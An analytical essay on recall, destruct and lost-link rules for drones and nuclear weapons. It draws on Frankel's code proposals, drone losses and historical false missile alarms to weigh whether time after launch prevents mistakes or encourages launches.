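Every drone needs a rule for what to do if it loses its link to its operators, who have to load the rule before take-off. Makers and operators use different rules, which makes drones harder for air traffic controllers to predict, according to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*. A US Navy training text, *System Considerations*, requires every drone to have an automatic means of recovery. A US military plan for the Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, combines several rules. In the version published by the digital-rights group EFF, the drone flies to a holding point with a place to ditch, then to a landing site if contact doesn't return.

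For an aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon towards its target, the choice looks like this:

| Rule when the link is lost | In a false alarm | In a real war, with the enemy jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Brings the weapon home | Turns back, so the jamming protects the target |
| Circle | Waits for a signal until fuel runs low | Can still attack if the signal returns in time |
| Crash harmlessly | Doesn't attack, but loses the aircraft and the weapon | Is lost to the jamming without reaching the target |
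| Continue | Attacks by mistake | Attacks as ordered |

The last rule alone works under any amount of jamming, but it alone can turn a radio fault into a nuclear strike. Crashing might suit a weapon that can't land, such as Burevestnik, but it would be a terrible rule for an aircraft, because an ordinary radio fault in peacetime would leave a nuclear bomb on the ground or the seabed.

Circling only postpones the choice, but the delay can be valuable. A drone that can fly for 80 hours and loses its link ten hours from home could circle for up to 60 hours and still get back. An enemy would have to keep up the jamming for two and a half days, but enemy fighters would also have that long to find the drone. Circling and then returning is probably the best compromise for a long-endurance aircraft.

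The rule for a failed link could also change once the aircraft receives the go order. The fail-safe procedure covers the time before that order, so designers also have to decide what the aircraft should do if the link fails afterwards. If it still turns back, an enemy who failed to block the order can stop the attack by jamming the link later, but if it flies on, leaders who sent the order because of a false alarm can't withdraw it.

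One compromise is to require a second confirmation nearer the target. Leaders would have more time to discover a mistake, but the aircraft would have to receive the confirmation closer to the enemy's jammers.

An aircraft with no receiver couldn't wait for a go order. It would either be committed to attack from take-off or never be able to attack. Horowitz and colleagues discuss cutting the link to keep hackers out. For an aircraft on patrol, this therefore makes sense only after the go order has arrived. Once the link is cut, the aircraft can't be recalled, even if it is still hours from its target.

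### The chance of guessing a code

A missile has to tell its owner's stop order from an enemy's. Frankel's solution was a random number that both the missile and the control centre store in advance. If the number has 32 binary digits, there are $2^{32}$ possibilities, or about 4.3 billion. An enemy who gets 100 guesses succeeds with a probability of

$$\frac{100}{2^{32}} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-8},$$

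or about 2.3 in 100 million.

The receiver has to limit the number of guesses, because a computer can run through 4.3 billion numbers quickly. Frankel proposes that it accept signals only briefly, just long enough to rule out transmission errors. A genuine order that arrives outside this window would also fail.

His slow signal gives some protection even without a strict limit. At 160 bits per second, one code takes a fifth of a second, so a receiver listening for ten minutes could take in only 3,000 codes. The chance that one of them was right would be less than one in a million. Trying every possible code would take 27 years.

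These odds are for a single missile. If 400 missiles have separate codes and an enemy gets 100 guesses at each, the chance of stopping at least one is about 1 in 107,000. The enemy would have to stop nearly all of them to escape retaliation.

An enemy who intercepts a destruct order sent as a random number learns nothing about the next number. If the order were the words "destroy the weapon" in cipher, an intercepted message could help a codebreaker read later ones.

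The owner would still have to change the codes from time to time, in case a spy had copied them, and send the new ones securely from the missile field to the control centre. Frankel suggested using a one-time pad, a second random number that both ends hold and use only once. For example, suppose the code is 011010 and the pad is 110110. The sender compares them digit by digit, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and sends the result, 010011. The control centre compares this with its own copy of the pad in the same way and recovers 011010. An eavesdropper without the pad learns nothing about the code, because every code is equally possible.

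### Why a spy is the greater danger

A spy who has copied the code doesn't need to guess. If the chance of such a theft is even 1 percent, it is about 430,000 times as likely as guessing a 32-bit code within 100 tries. Longer codes don't prevent theft, because a spy can copy 128 bits as easily as 32.

Frankel pointed out that a missile field needs codes only for its own missiles, so a spy there could endanger just a small part of the force. Higher command centres hold more codes, so he proposed dividing these into groups and storing each group at a separate protected site.

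He also suggested splitting each code so that no single centre had all of it. The simplest version needs every piece, so losing one centre would make recall impossible. He therefore proposed that $n$ of the $m$ pieces be enough to rebuild the code.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir had published an elegant way of doing this in 1979. Suppose any three pieces should be enough. The designer draws a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each centre one point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola and so reveal the number. Two points fit infinitely many parabolas. (The real method uses whole-number arithmetic in which two points leave every code equally likely.)

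Suppose five centres each hold a piece. Each piece has a 5 percent chance of being in a spy's hands, and each centre has a 10 percent chance of being out of contact when the order is needed. If any three pieces will do, the chance that the spy has enough is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{5-k} \approx 0.0012,$$

or about 0.12 percent, while the owner can rebuild the code 99.1 percent of the time. With the whole code at one centre, those figures would be 5 percent and 90 percent. Requiring all five pieces would cut the spy's chance to about 3 in 10 million, but the owner would succeed only 59 percent of the time.

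So splitting a code can improve both security and the chance that a recall gets through, which is unusual for a safeguard. But the calculation assumes that thefts are independent, and someone in the office that generates the codes could copy them all before the split. In Frankel's design the missile also stores the complete code, so an engineer with access to the receiver might steal it there. A modern digital signature would remove that weakness, because the missile would hold only a key that can check orders but not create them.

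Allen and Levin also say the owner could program the codes immediately before launch, which would give a spy very little time. But in an unauthorized launch, the code is meant to defeat the crew at the controls, so unless the equipment sends the new code to the control centre without their help, nobody there will be able to stop the missile.

Allen and Levin also acknowledge that everything depends on electronics nobody has tampered with. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico makes microelectronics for American nuclear weapons under heavy physical protection, and they want to add newer safeguards in chip design and supply. These would reduce the danger but wouldn't meet McGeorge Bundy's demand that a president be told there is no risk at all.

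### Frankel's disable code

Frankel tried to meet that demand with a second code. The destruct link would be on in peacetime and in a crisis. Once leaders had made an irreversible decision to attack, they could send a disable code that switched it off. Nobody could switch it on again by radio, so stolen destruct codes would then be useless to an enemy.

The obvious objection to closing the link is that the decision to attack might be a mistake. Leaders who believe a false alarm also think they have good reason to attack, and if they have closed the link, they cannot undo their error.

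Frankel saw this and made an exception for launch on warning, when a country fires before the reported attack has arrived. In that case the control centre would not be free to send the disable code. The exception is a good one because leaders only have to ask whether a nuclear weapon has exploded on their territory, without having to doubt themselves.

Even if the link stays open, leaders would have little time to use it. Suppose satellites report an attack at noon, with the first warheads due at 12:30. The president launches American missiles at 12:12, and they will land at 12:42. When nothing explodes at 12:30, 11 minutes remain to stop the missiles if the last minute of flight is unusable. Frankel's broadcast takes ten minutes, so leaders would have one minute to conclude that the alarm was false and order the missiles destroyed. If the broadcast took one minute, they would have ten minutes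 to decide.

The exception also weakens the assurance that the disable code was supposed to provide. If the attack is real, the link stays open for at least the 18 minutes between 12:12 and 12:30, during which an enemy who had stolen the codes could use them. A general worried about a surprise attack would especially not want to be vulnerable then.

Some mistakes fall outside the exception. For example, leaders might blame the wrong country for a real nuclear explosion in a harbour. They would then launch, send the disable code and be unable to recall the weapons. This matters little for ballistic missiles, since investigators would be unlikely to find the real culprit within half an hour. It would matter more for cruise missiles or uncrewed bombers, which can take many hours to arrive.

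The disable code therefore doesn't defeat the purpose of a destruct link, provided that leaders respect the exception, as Frankel's design relies on them to do. Frightened leaders who were sure the warning was real might send the code at once. A designer could guard against this by making the missile reject the code for the first 20 minutes after launch, though the armed forces would probably dislike that too.

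The disable code would be a second secret to protect. A rogue crew who had it could fire a missile and keep anyone else from disabling it. Frankel suggested keeping the code high in the chain of command, even if leaders passed launch authority down to lower commanders. The control centre could still stop a missile that a subordinate had fired because of a misunderstanding.

### What has happened to ordinary drones

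Conventional drones provide the best evidence of how lost-link rules work in practice. In the clearest failure, on 2 August 2010, US Navy operators in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight. Its software should have brought it back to base. Instead, FlightGlobal reported, it flew 32 kilometres in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control through a second ground station, and the Navy blamed a software fault.

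A year earlier, the United States had shot down one of its own drones, an MQ-9 Reaper. Operators lost control of it on 13 September 2009 during a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it kept flying towards the border. A crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds that the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and that repeated attempts to regain control had failed. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* calls it the first time a pilot had to shoot down an errant drone.

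A country could do the same to a stray nuclear drone if it had a fighter close enough. The bomb would come down with the drone, perhaps in another country's territory.

The explanation is much less certain for the RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone that came down in Iran in 2011. The NATO force in Kabul admitted that operators had lost control of an unarmed drone over western Afghanistan. According to AIN (2011), Iran first claimed on 4 December to have shot down an RQ-170, and four days later Iranian television showed an almost intact aircraft that closely resembled one. *Iranian TV shows images of ‘downed’ U.S. drone* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reports a different Iranian account, in which an electronic warfare unit took control of the drone and steered it to the ground.

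American officials told reporters unofficially that the drone had malfunctioned. Loren Thompson, an analyst and consultant to the drone's manufacturer, said that its software should have flown it back to base when it lost its link, according to Dawn (2011). He and several officials doubted that Iran could have jammed the drone's encrypted controls. Popular Science later wrote that Iran had probably jammed the drone and fed it false coordinates, but gave no evidence.

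The drone's intact airframe makes a shoot-down unlikely, but Iran could have taken control of it, or it could have come down fairly gently by itself. Both governments had reason to prefer their own version. In either case, a rule that should have brought the aircraft home failed.

Russia lost a much larger drone, a stealthy S-70 Okhotnik weighing more than 20 tonnes, on 5 October 2024. One of its own combat aircraft shot it down over eastern Ukraine. Video shows the attack, and Ukrainians recovered the wreckage near Kostyantynivka. Jennings cautions in *Ukraine conflict* that the footage can't confirm the common report that the attacker was an Su-57 fighter.

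Russia's reason for destroying the drone is inferred. Neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian government had officially commented when the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* appeared. Analysts told the BBC that Russia had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. Euromaidan Press' *UK intel* reports that Britain's defence ministry also thought Russia had likely lost control of the drone and destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. This explanation fits the video well, but nobody has shown whether jamming, a fault or an operator's mistake caused the loss of control.

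### How often drones stray

Individual cases don't give a failure rate. The largest public count comes from a Washington Post investigation, which found 418 crashes of American military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013, 194 of them in the most serious class, according to AFP's *More than 400 US military drones lost in crashes* (2014). Links were disrupted or lost in more than a quarter of the worst crashes, according to the Post's article as the Daily Herald reprinted it.

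That would be about 50 crashes in 12 years. The figure leaves out flights on which a drone lost contact and came home safely, so it isn't a rate of link failure. A lost link may also have resulted from an accident rather than caused it.

Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that thousands of Ukrainian drones attacked targets in Russia near Estonia in 2026, and that 39 of them entered Estonian airspace. Six came down in Estonia, and one of these hit the chimney of a power plant. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000, then 0.4 to 2 percent of the drones strayed into Estonia.

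The true share that went off course is probably higher, since others strayed elsewhere. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones entered the airspace of the Baltic states on one night in November, and that NATO sent up jets. Estonia's defence minister listed route-planning mistakes, technical errors and Russian air defences as possible causes, but no one has confirmed which mattered most.

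These are one-way attack drones flying into heavy defences. A nuclear-armed aircraft would be far better built, but it would also need to be extraordinarily reliable. Keeping 12 uncrewed bombers on patrol with 80-hour sorties takes about 1,750 flights a year. If 1 percent strayed, 17 or 18 armed aircraft would go astray each year. Limiting this to one aircraft in a century would require a rate of about 1 in 175,000 flights.

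The Estonian minister added that his country's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. When searchers found wreckage in August, the authorities couldn't tell when the drone had crossed the border. Even if an owner warned a neighbour about a lost low-flying aircraft, the neighbour might not find it.

### Hijacking is harder than jamming

An enemy can stop a recall just by jamming the signal, but taking over the aircraft requires sending orders that the aircraft accepts as genuine. Good codes make that very unlikely unless someone has stolen them or got into the software. The best-known public claim of such a takeover, Iran's claim about the RQ-170 drone, remains unproven.

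Hijacking is therefore a less common danger than a lost link, but a more serious one. A forged attack order could start a war, whereas a forged recall during a real war would make a country lose the use of one aircraft. Designers can account for this by requiring less authorisation for a recall than for an attack. For example, any one of five command centres might be able to recall the aircraft, while an attack would need codes from three.

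This would make it easier for a spy to recall the whole force, and the Strategic Air Command refused destruct links because it feared such interference. But an aircraft recalled with a stolen code lands with its weapon and can take off again once its owner has changed the codes, whereas a missile destroyed with one is lost. A country could therefore accept a recall link on its aircraft and still reject a destruct link on its missiles.

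### What onboard AI could do without a link

Better software could prevent some of these failures. An aircraft might recognize its position from the stars or the ground, notice that it was flying away from base, and shut down the faulty program. Even a simple independent check of this kind might have turned the Fire Scout round. AI could also choose another runway if the home base was under attack, or try a different radio.

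The S-70 is a reason not to rely on promised capabilities. Frontliner's *The downed Russian Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik-B drone in Ukraine* (2024) reports that a Russian defence official had announced that the aircraft would have AI and be able to attack autonomously. It still went astray, although it was a prototype and may not have had the promised software.

In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to control nuclear operations by itself. They noted that false inputs could cause it to make errors with high confidence, and that an enemy might corrupt its training data. AI has improved greatly since then and could probably now handle many of the unexpected faults they thought only a pilot could manage.

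They argue that however capable the software is, no one can train it to recognize preparations for a real surprise nuclear attack reliably, or test whether it does, because no one has data on what those preparations look like. Software on an aircraft that has lost its link shouldn't be used to judge whether the war is real. The sensors might detect flashes on the horizon, but the software couldn't determine with certainty who had fired or whether the aircraft's government still wanted the attack.

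If the two governments agree to a ceasefire while the link is down, the aircraft won't receive the order to stop. It might pick up the news from ordinary radio broadcasts, but an enemy could fake those far more easily than a coded recall.

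## Whether time after launch prevents mistakes or encourages launching

Even a perfect radio link to a weapon can't stop a mistaken attack unless someone discovers the mistake in time. Supporters of recall think the extra minutes or hours after launch would give leaders a good chance of discovering it. Critics worry that leaders who can change their minds later will launch on weaker evidence, and so launch by mistake more often.

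### How long false alarms have lasted

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles heading for the United States, and seconds later 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's display began to show missiles too, including 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed. SAC ended the alert after 33 minutes. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives these times and explains that a faulty computer part had been putting 2s into messages that should have contained only zeros.

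Other alarms were shorter, but most have two durations, one until somebody judged the alarm false and another until the alert or the doubt ended.

| Alarm | Cause | Judged false after | Alert or doubt over after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | Test data on live displays | Under 6 minutes | Not known |
| 28 May 1980, United States | Faulty computer part | At once | 6 seconds |
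| 3 June 1980, United States | The same part | A few minutes | 33 minutes |
| 6 June 1980, United States | The same part | About 2 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Under 5 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | Norwegian research rocket | Probably under 10 minutes | About 20 minutes |

The 1979 figure comes from Brown's account to the president, which a White House aide forwarded with a short covering note (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*). Officers doubted the warning within a minute because the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches.

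Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, estimates that the alarms of 1979, June 1980, 1983 and 1995 each lasted less than ten minutes. That is about how long officers took to reach a judgment, but the alert of 3 June clearly lasted longer. A Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains most of the difference. It found that the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, and that the duty officer at the Pentagon then called a higher-level conference to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat.

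In 1983 the gap between judging an alarm false and knowing it was false was more serious. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), Stanislav Petrov decided that the Soviet alarm was false less than five minutes after it began, largely because of "a funny feeling in my gut". He recalled becoming certain only after 23 minutes, when no missiles had landed. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he says he had all the data to suggest an attack, and that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported one.

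The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) repeats a story about an American alarm from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning and told of 250 Soviet missiles, then of 2,200. He was supposedly within a minute of calling Carter when a last call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The story is usually linked to the alarm of November 1979, but Forden says that alarm started shortly before 9 a.m. The hour and the number of missiles fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 much better.

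### Why these alarms are only a rough guide

Officers cleared all of these alarms without launching a nuclear weapon. Recall would matter in an alarm convincing enough for leaders to act on, and there is no example of one.

The American warning system filters out most errors before they reach a president. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 147 conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached the next level, which brings in more senior commanders, and none reached the last level, at which the president joins.

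Much of this filtering depends on comparing data from satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket, with data from radars, which detect the object itself. The 2011 American instruction examined in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, relies on this comparison but includes the caveat that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". An error that appeared in both kinds of sensor would be very rare, but it would be much harder to dismiss than the random numbers of June 1980.

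Leaders would be more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis. Scott Sagan argues that if the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had happened during Soviet missile tests or serious tension with Moscow, officers might have launched bombers or done something worse. It is therefore risky to assume that a mistake serious enough to cause a launch would be cleared up in six minutes.

A false missile alarm, though, can last only a limited time. If the warning is of ICBMs, half an hour without an explosion should be enough to show that it was false, however convincing the displays are. Other mistakes, such as blaming the wrong country for a real explosion, have no such time limit.

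### What leaders would still have time to stop

Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, cite an estimate that an American president would have at most 12 minutes to decide how to respond to a missile attack. Suppose a government receives a false alarm at noon on a Monday and launches its weapons at 12:12. The table shows the latest time leaders could decide to stop each one, assuming that a stop order takes one minute to send and that a missile can't be stopped in the last minute of its flight.

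| Weapon | Travel time | Latest decision to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile without a destruct link | 30 minutes | 12:12, before it leaves |
| Submarine missile fired from close range, with a link | 10 minutes | 12:20 |
| Land-based missile with a link | 30 minutes | 12:40 |
| Bomber with gravity bombs, 5,000 miles from its target | 10 hours | About 10 p.m. |
| Nuclear torpedo, 2,900 nautical miles at 70 knots | 41 hours | Early Wednesday, if it can receive the order |

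If officers judge the alarm false within ten minutes, as they did in the past, nothing is launched. If they learn it was false only at 12:30, when no warheads arrive, it is ten minutes too late to stop the submarine missile, but there is still time to stop the land-based one. If leaders take as long as SAC took to end its alert on 3 June 1980, they decide at 12:33. The order then reaches the land-based missile in time if the broadcast takes one minute, but two minutes late if it takes the ten minutes that Frankel planned.

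For submarine-launched missiles, the delay before launch may be more useful than a destruct link. Brown and Lewis say a submarine needs 12 minutes to carry out a launch order, compared with two for a land-based missile. If the submarine is still receiving messages, leaders could cancel the order before the missile is launched, without adding equipment to the warhead.

The bomber and the torpedo take hours to reach their targets, so almost any false missile alarm would be over before they arrived. That is also enough time to catch some mistakes that take longer to discover, such as a misread intelligence report. But the second half of a bomber's flight is less useful for catching mistakes than the first, because by then the bomber may be close to enemy airspace and the enemy may be shooting at it.

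The table also leaves out what the target country does. Its satellites could see the missiles by 12:13. If its leaders also took 12 minutes to decide, and their missiles took three minutes to launch, those missiles would be in the air by 12:28, two minutes before the first government could learn of its mistake from the silence at 12:30. Three minutes is realistic. In a report to Carter described by the National Security Archive (2019), the State Department thought that as many as 70 percent of Soviet ICBMs could be ready to launch in about that time.

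The practical point of no return for a large missile launch might be the moment the other side decides to reply. After that, a destruct link could still save the people targeted by the first missiles, but it could save those targeted by the reply only if both countries had links and trusted each other enough to use them within a few minutes. A single missile would leave more time, because the target country would have less reason to reply quickly.

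### The chance that everything works

To avert a disaster after launch, leaders have to discover the mistake in time, the stop order has to arrive, and every vehicle has to obey it. If these steps are independent, the chances multiply:

$$P = P_{\text{discovery}} \times P_{\text{arrival}} \times P_{\text{obedience}}.$$

Say leaders have an 80 percent chance of discovering the mistake and a 90 percent chance of getting the order through. Each vehicle that receives it obeys with a probability of 99 percent. All of 10 vehicles then obey with a probability of $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$, but all of 100 obey with a probability of only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The overall chance of success is

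$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.90 \approx 0.65$$

for 10 vehicles, and about 0.26 for 100. For 400 missiles it would be little more than 1 percent.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has recalled a nuclear force that had orders to attack, but they show where better engineering would help most. Discovering the mistake is the weakest step with 10 vehicles, but with 100 the weakest by far is getting every vehicle to obey. Raising the chance that all 100 obey to 90 percent would require each vehicle to fail less than once in about 950 attempts.

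Failures to obey, like missed messages, may occur together, because vehicles of the same type share software and crews share training. That would raise the chance of complete success above 37 percent and make complete failure much more likely than the formula implies.

A destruct order that works on 99 of 100 missiles should still count as a partial success, because it spares 99 targets. The remaining missile may destroy a city, and the country attacked may retaliate, but a government could more plausibly explain one explosion than a hundred.

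Most of this multiplication does not apply to bombers under the fail-safe procedure until they receive a go order. After that it applies in full, as it does to any missile in flight. For a bomber in the air, time before the go order is therefore safer than the same amount of time after it.

### Why a way back might lead to more launches

Leaders would probably launch nuclear weapons more often if they could recall them, because they might be able to reverse a mistaken launch. This complicates the case for recall.

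Suppose a leader believes that attacking by mistake would be nine times as bad as losing the missile force by waiting through a real attack. It makes sense for this leader to launch only if more than 90 percent sure that the attack is real. Now add a destruct link that would undo 65 percent of mistaken launches. The expected harm of a mistaken launch falls from 9 to 3.15, and the leader should launch at

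$$\frac{3.15}{1 + 3.15} \approx 76\ \text{percent}$$

certainty. If the leader believes that the link works 90 percent of the time, the threshold falls to 47 percent, which is slightly worse than a coin toss.

The leader would consider this an improvement, because it means losing fewer missiles to real attacks while accepting some extra mistakes. But a leader might believe the link is much more reliable than it is, or give little weight to the people in the targeted country, who gain nothing from a better-protected missile force and suffer whenever the link fails.

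More launches don't necessarily mean more disasters. If recall stops a fraction $P$ of mistaken launches, it reduces the number of mistaken strikes as long as launches on false alarms rise by a factor of less than

$$\frac{1}{1-P}.$$

With the 65 percent from the 10-vehicle example, leaders could launch on almost 2.9 times as many false alarms before recall did more harm than good. With the 26 percent for 100 vehicles, the limit is 1.4 times. A reliable recall can therefore do more good than harm even if it makes leaders much more willing to launch, while an unreliable one could easily make things worse. The limits are lower if a launch can provoke the enemy before the recall. If that happened half the time, the limit for 10 vehicles would fall from 2.9 to about 1.5.

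### What commanders have done with bombers

There is good evidence that being able to recall bombers encourages people to launch them. In 1958, the chief of staff of the U.S. Air Force argued for launching bombers on an alarm too doubtful to justify launching missiles, because bombers could turn back. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 kept the same distinction. It said the United States would not rely on launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner", according to the National Security Archive. It also said the country must be ready to launch "our recallable bomber forces" on warning of a Soviet attack.

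SAC's behaviour in June 1980 fits this pattern. It sent crews to start their engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Hart and Goldwater considered this a prudent step that did not lead automatically to an attack. One aircraft, an airborne command post in the Pacific, did take off on 3 June. In their account, it left after the commander responsible for warning had confirmed that there was no threat, because the earlier conference had set the procedure in motion.

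Commanders also showed restraint in these incidents. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off in November 1979, but no nuclear-armed bombers did. In June 1980 none even taxied. If being able to recall bombers had made commanders reckless, they might have launched some during these alarms. Repeated false alarms instead made SAC more careful even about having crews start their engines. After the June alarms, it told its duty officer to compare the processed warning with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

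The restraint may also have come from people growing used to false alarms. Harold Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. People who have seen many false alarms might be slow to launch anything, recallable or not, which would reduce the protection bombers gain from an early take-off.

### Frankel's extra 20 minutes

Missiles are a harder case because launching one is already an attack. Launch on warning protects land-based missiles that an attack might destroy in their silos, but it forces leaders to trust their sensors.

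American officials disagreed about launching on warning for decades. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, reportedly became furious and told a general that the United States would never do it while he and President Kennedy were in office. In 1969 a White House analyst warned that half the initial reports from one type of radar were false. Even so, on 1 October 1979 the war plan gained an option to launch Minuteman missiles under attack. William Odom, the White House aide who later passed on Brown's report, wanted the option cancelled, arguing that the sensors were not good enough and that the missiles would hit mostly empty Soviet silos. The alarm of 9 November came less than six weeks after the option took effect.

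A Pentagon study had made the objection the year before, saying that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

Frankel thought a destruct link would give leaders about 20 extra minutes to work out whether an attack was real. An enemy may doubt that a president would fire on a few minutes' warning, but would have less reason to doubt it if the president could still undo the decision. The threat to launch "some fraction" of the ICBMs on warning would therefore be more credible, and so a better deterrent to a first strike.

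A more credible threat is a real advantage, but the threat becomes more credible only because leaders become more willing to launch, which is what worries the critics. Supporters can't claim the extra deterrence and also assume that the number of launches on false alarms will stay the same.

Frankel also considered the fear that a president might use abortable missiles to play "chicken" by launching a few at an enemy, demanding a concession, and promising to destroy them if the enemy conceded in time. He replied that 40 years of nuclear history hardly suggested this as a realistic scenario. That history is fairly reassuring about the caution of leaders, but it is weak evidence about destruct links, because nobody in those 40 years had a missile that could be stopped after launch. Bombers are the closest comparison, and governments repeatedly used them to put pressure on each other.

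Launching missiles to force concessions, with the option of destroying them in flight, would still be far more dangerous than a show of force with bombers. The enemy would have less than half an hour to agree to terms and could fire back in that time. A president cautious enough to want a destruct link would probably recognize this danger, but a reckless one might not. The system's safety would therefore depend on the character of whoever is in office, which is limited reassurance.

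Brown and Lewis suggest giving leaders time before launch instead. They want the president to order the armed forces to plan and practise for retaliation that comes days after an attack. Submarines make this possible because an enemy can't easily find them and they don't need to fire early to survive. Leaders would have much more time than Frankel's 20 minutes, and nothing would be in the air for an enemy to misread. But the United States would have to accept losing many silo-based missiles in a real attack, and trust that its command network would survive for days. Their plan also does nothing about unauthorized launches, which were Frankel's main concern.

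### What the other side sees

A government that launches bombers under the fail-safe procedure knows that they will turn back unless they receive a go order, but the country they are flying towards cannot tell this from seeing them approach.

In *Is It a Nuke?* (2020), James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts an aircraft as launched at take-off if leaders have already decided to attack, and otherwise only when they make that decision. Two identical bombers could therefore take off together and fly identical routes with only one of them counted as launched, and no radar could show which one it was.

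The Soviet Union made a similar complaint in April 1958, when it asked the United Nations Security Council to stop American bombers from flying towards Soviet borders with nuclear weapons. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, asked what would happen if Soviet bombers did the same. He warned that the two fleets might notice each other and that each side would conclude that a real attack had begun. The Americans replied by citing the fail-safe procedure.

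Gromyko's argument is sound, although the protest was partly propaganda and there is no sign that the flights brought the Soviet Union close to firing. The American assurance was true, but it probably did little to calm anyone, because a country planning a surprise attack would have given the same assurance.

In October 1969, President Richard Nixon secretly ordered a worldwide alert of American forces, hoping that Moscow would fear he might do something drastic over Vietnam and would press North Vietnam to compromise. The alert ended with nuclear-armed B-52s flying patrols in the far north. The National Security Archive connects the alert with the "madman theory", the idea that a leader can gain by seeming irrational.

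Nixon could take this risk partly because the bombers could be recalled, so the alert is the best real example of the possibility of recall encouraging a dangerous flight. It is poor evidence of how an adversary interprets such a flight, because the Soviet Union did not visibly change its policy on Vietnam and the public record doesn't clearly show what its leaders thought of the flights. They may have missed the signal, taken it for a bluff, or been frightened and kept quiet.

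Acton describes other signals that went wrong. During the 1973 Middle East war, the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was sending nuclear warheads to Egypt. This belief helped prompt an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted a Soviet one. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers near North Korea as a show of conventional force. The bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons, but North Korea described one of the flights as a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". North Korea may have been exaggerating, but if it meant what it said, it had misread both the purpose of the flight and what the aircraft could carry.

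A false alarm can frighten the other side even if no bombers are launched. After press reports of the November 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. When reporters later asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a defense official said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's.

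A missile with a destruct link would be harder to explain than a bomber, because there is so little time. In 1995, Russian officers treated a Norwegian rocket carrying scientific instruments as a possible attack, even though the scientists had notified neighbouring countries in advance. According to the Nuclear Museum, a general in the Russian warning system recalled that a civilian rocket and a nuclear missile look practically the same early in flight. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase that connected him to his military advisers.

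It is unclear how dangerous this was. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, and discusses whether he was right. Forden is fairly confident that Yeltsin's display showed no massive attack, because Russian satellites were still watching the American missile fields. But the satellite data was reassuring only because the American missiles were in their silos. If they had been in the air, even with working destruct links, the data would have confirmed Yeltsin's fears.

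### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Both effects are probably real. Which is larger depends on how much more often leaders would launch if they could recall the weapons, how often a recall would succeed, and how the other side would react in the meantime.

War games could test whether being able to stop missiles after launch makes officials more likely to launch them. Researchers could give former officials the same ambiguous warning and tell half of them that they could destroy their missiles during the half-hour after launch. If 10 percent of those without this option launched and 15 percent of those with it did, the option would have increased launches by a factor of 1.5. It would then reduce mistaken strikes if it worked more than a third of the time. If launches tripled, it would have to work more than two-thirds of the time. Players in a game don't face real deaths, so the ratio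 between the groups' launch rates would be more informative than either rate alone.

Unannounced drills could measure how reliably bombers can be recalled after they are ordered to attack. Exercises have tested whether bombers receive the attack order, but a more useful test here would send out a large force, give it a simulated attack order, withdraw the order, and count the aircraft that would have continued.

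Records of past false alarms could also help if they showed when each commander stopped believing the warning, as well as when the alert ended. A few alarms that fooled senior people for 15 or 20 minutes would be strong evidence that time after launch is valuable. If doubts nearly always appeared within five minutes, better procedures before launch would provide most of the same protection.

The other side's reaction is the hardest to test. Soviet military records from October 1969 would be particularly useful, because American bombers flew with nuclear weapons that month and Moscow received no explanation beforehand. If Soviet commanders responded by raising the readiness of their own missiles, the flights made a mistaken Soviet launch more likely, even though the United States could recall the bombers at any time.
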